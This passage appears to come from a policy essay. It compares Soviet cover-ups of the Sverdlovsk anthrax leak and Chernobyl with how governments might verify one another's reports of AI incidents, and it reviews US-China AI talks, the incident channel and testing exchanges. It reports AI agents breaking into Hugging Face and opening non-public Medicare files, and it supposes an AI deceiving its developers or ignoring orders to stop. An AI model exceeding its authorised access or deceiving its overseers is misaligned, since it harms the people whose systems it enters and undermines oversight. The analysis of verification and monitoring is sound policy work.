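Other evidence supported the map. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported that autopsy material kept by Russian pathologists showed the victims had inhaled the spores. A Russian newspaper had already quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who was the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, as saying that the KGB had admitted the military was the cause. But some Russian officials still blame tainted meat, according to The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak Russia Didn't Want the World*.

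### Why the accounts worked

Much of what the Soviet doctors said was true. Their figure of 64 deaths was close to the team's 66, and their dates for the first and last cases were within three days of the team's. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax. Health officials had put up posters about uninspected meat, and officials at highway checkpoints had confiscated and burned it. An American who managed to confirm any of this would have become more confident in the whole story, although none of it showed how the victims had caught the disease.

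In both cases the Soviet Union admitted something embarrassing but hid something much more damaging. Blaming careless operators disgraced one power station, while the faulty shutdown system threatened a large part of the nuclear industry. The story about bad meat disgraced local food inspectors, but a leak from Compound 19 pointed to an illegal weapons programme. A state's embarrassing admissions are therefore weak evidence that it is generally honest if it has a larger interest to protect.

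Suppose a rival sees a 50 per cent chance that an AI system has a serious fault, and thinks its owner is equally likely to be candid (reporting every fault), secretive (reporting none) or selective (reporting only minor ones). The owner then publishes a list of only minor faults, which rules out the secretive owner. If the rival overlooks the possibility that the owner is selective, it will conclude that the owner is candid and the system has no serious fault, when it should still see a one in three chance of a serious fault.

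Unravelling, in which others infer bad news from silence, also fails here. Few of the listeners in Vienna knew to ask about the control rods, so they could not notice that the delegates had left them out. A rival needs its own list of what could have gone wrong before it reads the report. For an AI accident, it might ask whether the system ignored an instruction to stop, or whether the attempt to stop it made matters worse, as may have happened at Chernobyl.

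### What could expose a false account of an AI accident

The analysts who suspected the control rods could rely on reactor physics, which is the same in every country. If the reported causes could not produce the reported surge, the report had left something out. There is no comparable theory of AI behaviour. A developer could blame an accident on a badly worded instruction when the real cause lay in the model's training, and an outsider could rarely calculate that the instruction was not enough to cause it. Outsiders could still check simpler claims, such as whether the computers listed in the report could have done the reported amount of work in the time stated.

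An AI incident would also leave fewer physical traces than the Soviet accidents did. Moscow could not stop Chernobyl's fallout from reaching Sweden, and decades after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, scientists recovered the anthrax genome from stored autopsy specimens, according to Infection Control Today's *TGen NAU Study Generates Soviet Anthrax Pathogen Genome*. An AI system that breaks into a foreign company leaves traces there, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. But if a system deceives its developers inside their own network, the only traces may be on computers that the developers control.

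A stored copy of the model is the closest thing to an autopsy specimen. Investigators could run it years later to see whether it repeated the behaviour, if they also had the software and instructions that the developers had used. But a developer can delete a model in moments, and might have legitimate reasons for deleting a dangerous one.

AI developers produce many records, including logs, test results and staff messages, but a government could alter them or keep them secret for years. The Politburo's discussions of Chernobyl took years to come out. To make alterations detectable, a developer could give a third party a cryptographic fingerprint of each log when it creates the log. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and editing the file changes the code. It reveals nothing useful about the contents, but investigators could later use it to check whether anyone had edited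 the log. Fingerprints could not show that the developer had logged everything.

Insiders may be the best source of information, at least in open countries. Olga Yampolskaya, one of the four doctors Meselson met in Moscow, later co-authored the study that disproved the official account. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the leak from what colleagues had told him. Engineers at commercial AI laboratories often change employers and talk to journalists. Engineers in a secret military project would find both much harder, so a rival should give more weight to the absence of whistleblowers at a commercial laboratory than at a military one.

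Checking such reports takes time. The Soviet Union acknowledged the positive scram about a year after the Vienna meeting, the IAEA's advisers took six years to revise their report, and Meselson's team, which could get in only after the Soviet Union collapsed, published 15 years after the outbreak. A government deciding whether to sabotage an AI project may have only weeks. It could ask the other side to preserve the model, deposit fingerprints of the logs and promise not to punish staff who speak to investigators. These steps would not verify the report straight away, but a state hiding the main cause would risk more by agreeing to them than an honest state would.

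## What governments have told one another about AI

Since 2024 the United States and China have held talks on AI, issued statements about it and agreed to set up an emergency channel. Neither has publicly given the other anything as detailed as the Soviet report on Chernobyl. They have mostly exchanged promises and declarations of principle, which were easy to make and hard for the other side to check.

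### The Geneva talks

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping authorised talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap.

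The Chinese officials may have meant what they said. Sullivan thinks China was focused on using AI throughout its economy and saw loss of control as a rather abstract problem. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, is more suspicious, because Chinese engineers follow American AI closely.

If the officials really did not fear a runaway system, American evidence of control would have done little to reassure them and might have made American AI look more useful as a weapon. If they were pretending not to care in order to avoid making concessions, the evidence might have interested them a good deal. But Sullivan and Remler both served the American government, which had reason to blame the other side for a disappointing meeting.

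Neither delegation seems to have tried to show that its country's systems were under control. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to restrictions on chips, and the two sides issued separate accounts and announced no joint project. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's delegation, and the technical ministries supported it. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship with the United States.

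The Geneva meeting might therefore have included few experts who could interpret test results. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, cite the meeting as a reason to send technical experts alongside senior officials. The two governments never held a second round, according to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026).

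### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, and the White House announced that both had affirmed the need to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control.

This wording is narrower than a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, though people sometimes describe it that way. A government could let AI search radar data for incoming missiles, estimate how many were real and recommend a response, as long as a person made the decision. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in these systems unrealistic, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He would rather the two countries agreed on detailed red lines.

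The United States gave up almost nothing by making the promise, since it had already adopted the same policy in 2022. China may have given up slightly more, given how wary its officials were of American proposals for limits. But there is little sign that either government wanted to let a machine decide to start a nuclear war.

Neither government could check the other's compliance with the statement, as with the 1994 agreement to stop aiming missiles. An inspector would need to see the software and procedures that connect a warning to a launch, which are among a nuclear power's most sensitive secrets. Even then, the inspector could not tell whether an officer with a few minutes to decide would ever overrule the machine. Sullivan still valued the statement as proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI.

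The statement also did not address whether developers could control their AI systems. A country could have humans make every nuclear decision and still lose control of an AI agent in a commercial laboratory.

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but found it not particularly interested. As of April 2025, the administration had not indicated whether it would do so, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), published by Sandia National Laboratories. For the next year, the two governments' disputes over AI were mostly about who could buy which chips.

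### Talks resume after Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release widely. The Los Angeles Times reported that alarm over the model in Washington and Beijing had led officials to discuss an emergency channel before President Trump's visit to China in May.

The alarm was mainly about what the model could do. Officials and companies saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into government databases and banks. Remler said many Chinese engineers were impressed "to the point of despair", and some leaders of Chinese laboratories thought they might never catch up. So China had reason to fear American AI that worked as intended, as well as an accident.

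On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesman on development, governance and "common welfare", but not on loss of control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had a more specific worry and wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) likewise names terrorists and criminal gangs as the shared concern.

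Preventing the theft of a model is a small part of controlling it. A laboratory could guard its weights perfectly and still have a model that ignored instructions. Criminals were also an easy subject for two rivals to discuss, because neither had to admit anything about its own systems or accept limits on how it used them.

Asked on Fox News whether the United States and China might agree on AI guardrails, Trump said that they might, but that it was hard "when we are competing with each other". His answer would have given Chinese officials little reason to think that Washington put control ahead of speed.

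Semafor found that American politicians disagreed about the value of talks with China, though not along party lines, and that some thought talks could backfire. In June, People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and creating barriers to cooperation.

Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand in AI, according to Asia Times (2026). A government that offers reassurance may look worried about losing, especially to an audience that wants to believe it is.

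Bessent had suggested the dialogue could begin within four to eight weeks of the May summit. In early September, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University still described it as a future event and urged both governments to move quickly.

### The incident channel

When Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). It called the technology "super intelligence" at Trump's insistence. China's foreign ministry confirmed both the channel and the dialogue, according to AP's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*.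 The ministry also said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

This was the first step to address events that a rival might mistake for an attack. Before the summit, Bessent said that the two sides had discussed a way to communicate about uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). In May he had emphasised only the risk that outsiders might get hold of the models.

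But the White House did not explain who would run the channel or which incidents would require a call. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that what each side would have to tell the other was also unclear. Until the two governments settle these questions, neither can accuse the other of failing to use the channel.

Experts who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, expected different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the governments would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

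How much a rival learned would depend on which threshold governments chose. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company as they broke into Hugging Face, Triolo's threshold would have required a call. Chan's might not have, because nobody was hurt and no essential service stopped. With a low threshold, each government would regularly hear about small incidents and could use them to judge the other's control of its AI. But governments would also have to make many embarrassing calls, some of which would reveal what an unreleased model could do.

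Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. A government can use a hotline to share only what it knows. OpenAI took about a week to notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so an American official using a hotline during that week would have had nothing to report about the attack.

Even a prompt call might not convince the other side. India told Pakistan that its missile had been an accident, and Pakistan asked for a joint inquiry. A Chinese official who heard that an American AI agent had acted on its own would want to see logs, and the September announcement did not require either side to provide them. The channel may be more useful for practical requests, such as asking the other side to disconnect particular servers, because it can act on them without deciding whether to believe the caller's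 explanation.

The two leaders also described the technology very differently. Xi said that they should "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). According to China's account of the talks, he told Trump that they could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). Trump said that the United States would not put on the brakes (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

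### The Australian Medicare portal

News of an AI incident can arrive months late, even between friendly countries. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of this until September, and OpenAI apologised in October. VOA cites the breach and the Hugging Face intrusion as examples of what an incident channel would have to deal with.

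Australia is an American ally and was never likely to sabotage OpenAI. Allies are the easiest countries to tell about an accident because they have little reason to treat it as an attack. If Australia had to wait about three months, China could hardly expect to hear sooner without a firm rule.

The apology came from OpenAI, but a rival would care more about what the American government had known. The answer would reflect badly on Washington either way, whatever American officials told Canberra in private. If Washington knew before September, it left an ally uninformed about an intrusion into a government health system, and if it did not know, it was in no position to vouch for OpenAI's agents over the summer.

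The delay also weakens later claims of control, because a lack of reports is then poorer evidence that nothing has gone wrong. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of one serious incident in a given year, equally likely to happen in any month. If companies reported every incident at once, a year without reports would mean that none had happened. With a three-month delay, the rival should still think there was about a 14 per cent chance of an incident. It would have to have happened in the last three months, when the developers would be running their newest systems.

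This assumes that every incident eventually becomes public. A rival that saw OpenAI disclose the Medicare breach after three months might reasonably wonder whether other breaches had taken longer to disclose or had gone unnoticed. But it should give some credit for the disclosure, since a country whose companies never disclose incidents may just have worse monitoring or fewer scruples.

Notification deadlines would help. If the United States required its companies to report unauthorised access within, say, 72 hours, and promised to inform the affected country soon afterwards, one late report would put it visibly in breach. That would tie its hands somewhat, which a promise to use a hotline when appropriate barely does.

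### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the two governments expected to use their next meeting to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Exchanging test methods would be more useful than agreeing on another principle. American experts could learn whether Chinese laboratories test for loss of control at all, or mainly for forbidden content and criminal misuse. A laboratory that had never tried to measure whether its agents obey an order to stop would find it hard to invent a convincing description of such a test. The exchange would also give away far less than opening a model to inspectors. It would not prove that any system was under control,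 however, because a country could describe excellent tests that its own systems fail.

Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

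The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He described the agreement in two ways, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

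The broader of these promises would require a person to take part whenever an air defence system chose which of fifty drones to shoot down first, while the narrower would let an officer approve an offensive and leave everything after that to machines. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe a general who weighs the alternatives or a tired lieutenant who approves a recommendation every ten seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, wartime pressure could lead commanders to rely on whatever the machine recommended.

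Neither government put the understanding into a written statement after the talks, VOA reported, so neither can quote the other's promise back to it, let alone check whether the other is keeping it. The leaders were willing to put other commitments in writing. That same day Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, but the summary in Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026) does not mention AI among the declaration's subjects. The lack of a text on AI may mean only that officials ran out of time, but it would also be expected if the two sides understood the agreement differently.

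The understanding also concerned military commanders rather than developers, so it could slightly reassure a rival that feared an automated war, but not one that feared a research system escaping from a laboratory.

In his message for the summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but added that "we have to watch it". Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump's remark did not contradict Bessent's account, because a government can control its AI without accepting international rules. But it made the United States less likely to accept outside checks on American systems soon.

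### What each government can show about its companies

A government would first have to obtain better evidence than this from its own companies before it could give it to a rival. The United States relies mostly on the companies' consent. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

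The auditors could be the most useful part of the accord. An auditor who could see unreleased models, incident logs and decisions to ignore alerts would know much of what a rival most wants to know. But the accord would reassure Beijing only if Beijing learned what the auditors had found and had some reason to trust auditors paid by American companies. A company with something to hide could also withdraw, and if it did so openly, a rival would learn a good deal from that.

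China has more legal power over its developers. Since 2023 it has required companies that offer certain generative AI services to the public to carry out security assessments and register their algorithms. In September 2025 its national cybersecurity standards committee published a second version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which lists loss of human control among the risks. However, the framework is only guidance, and the compulsory assessments focus heavily on politically and socially forbidden content. A model can pass tests for such content and still be a danger to computer networks.

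The 2023 rules also exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public. The Hugging Face intrusion exposed the same gap in the United States, where the most worrying system was not for sale. Neither country has publicly shown the other how it supervises such systems.

In theory, Beijing should find it easier than Washington to collect safety evidence but harder to be believed. American journalists, courts and former employees can contradict an American company. Chinese officials can order a company to hand over its records, but foreign readers would have fewer ways to find out what those officials had left out. Xi's repeated statements that AI must stay under human control do not solve this problem, because he has offered no evidence that any Chinese system meets that goal.

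National AI institutes have shown that governments can test systems together. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint evaluation of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release. The American institute reported that attackers could get around the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. Such an unflattering result is more believable than praise, especially since a second government took part in the work.

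That month nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan and Kenya, formed a network of institutes with the European Commission's AI office to develop shared tests. China was not a founding member. The members were mostly friendly countries, which made it easier to share sensitive results but also made reassurance less necessary. Membership did not guarantee prompt warnings either, since Australia still learned of the Medicare breach about three months late.

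Some Chinese scholars want something similar with the United States. *China-US launch AI dialogue* reports that Xiao has proposed that the two countries hold technical exchanges on safety evaluation and run exercises jointly or in parallel. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging incident reports and test methods, but warns that China would not accept "being folded passively" into assessments that the United States designed alone.

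Parallel testing could get around part of this problem. Each government would run an agreed set of tests on its own companies' models and give the other the results, so neither would have to let foreign engineers into a laboratory. Each could then repeat the tests on the other country's released models, though not on its unreleased ones. A large discrepancy would suggest that somebody had cheated or made a mistake.

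### What the governments were trying to achieve

No public evidence shows that either government took any of these steps to keep the other from sabotaging or attacking its AI projects. Other motives explain most of what they did.

| Possible aim | What a government with this aim might do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Avert sabotage or attack | Offer evidence about its most capable systems, including unreleased ones | No public example |
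| Reduce accidents and misuse | Agree on alerts, tests and ways to keep models from criminals | A channel without published rules, and a plan to exchange testing methods |
| Protect trade | Raise chips and tariffs in the same talks | China objected to chip controls in Geneva, and every step in 2026 came at or near a summit that also dealt with trade |
| Gain prestige | Present itself to the world as a responsible leader | Xi spoke of human control, and China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July |

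The best evidence that states aim to avert an attack comes from people worried about misunderstandings. Before the May summit, Xiao warned that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao, 2026), a translation of her article for *Foreign Policy*, argues that dialogue could build technical confidence and keep competition from causing a crisis. Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", though he may have meant political systems.

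But a hotline lets a government explain an intrusion that has already happened, so that the victim does not retaliate. To prevent sabotage of its AI project, a government would need to convince its rival, before anything went wrong, that the project was safe to leave alone. The September military memorandum serves the same purpose as the hotline, and two nuclear powers would want it even if neither had ever trained an AI model.

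The trade explanation fits China's behaviour particularly well. Xi broke with decades of practice to greet Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* interprets this as an attempt to contain the dispute over chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". Talks on AI safety gave Beijing another reason to keep meeting Trump, whom it apparently found easier to deal with than the rest of Washington.

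One could call export controls a slow form of preventive action, because they are coercive and meant to hold back another country's AI. On that view, China has been trying to avert preventive action all along. But it has not done so by proving that its systems are under control, and American officials have not offered to relax export controls in return for such proof. Bessent said the United States needed to keep its lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He was worried about how people used those models, and better control by their owners would not remove that worry.

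American behaviour is even harder to reconcile with a policy of reassurance. The United States has more capable systems than China, and its accidents, including those involving Hugging Face and Medicare, are better known. If it had feared that China might sabotage its laboratories, it would have had good reason to talk less about winning and more about control. Instead, Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins", which is very unlikely to reassure a rival that fears domination.

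Ordinary concern about safety is still a good explanation for why the channel exists. Mythos frightened both governments, and either could be attacked by criminals using AI or by an AI agent that nobody was directing. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both had an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but that their commitment to competing made bold joint action very difficult. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September agreement might already be close to the most the relationship could bear, but he still saw the dialogue as a confidence-building measure.

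The lack of evidence that governments fear sabotage is not conclusive, because a government with that fear would probably keep quiet about it. Saying so in public could reveal a weakness or suggest the idea to a rival. Intelligence agencies may have exchanged assurances that will stay secret for decades. Still, this would be easier to believe if the public record contained at least one step in the same direction that burdened the government taking it, such as an inspection, a deposit or a binding deadline for reporting accidents.

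Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. In July, American officials were already planning to use the summit for that meeting, according to *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026). Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown's CSET, told VOA that the most realistic short-term goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. A more telling result would be a short written text that named the offices at each end of the incident channel, defined unauthorised access by an AI agent as a reason to call, and set a deadline in days.
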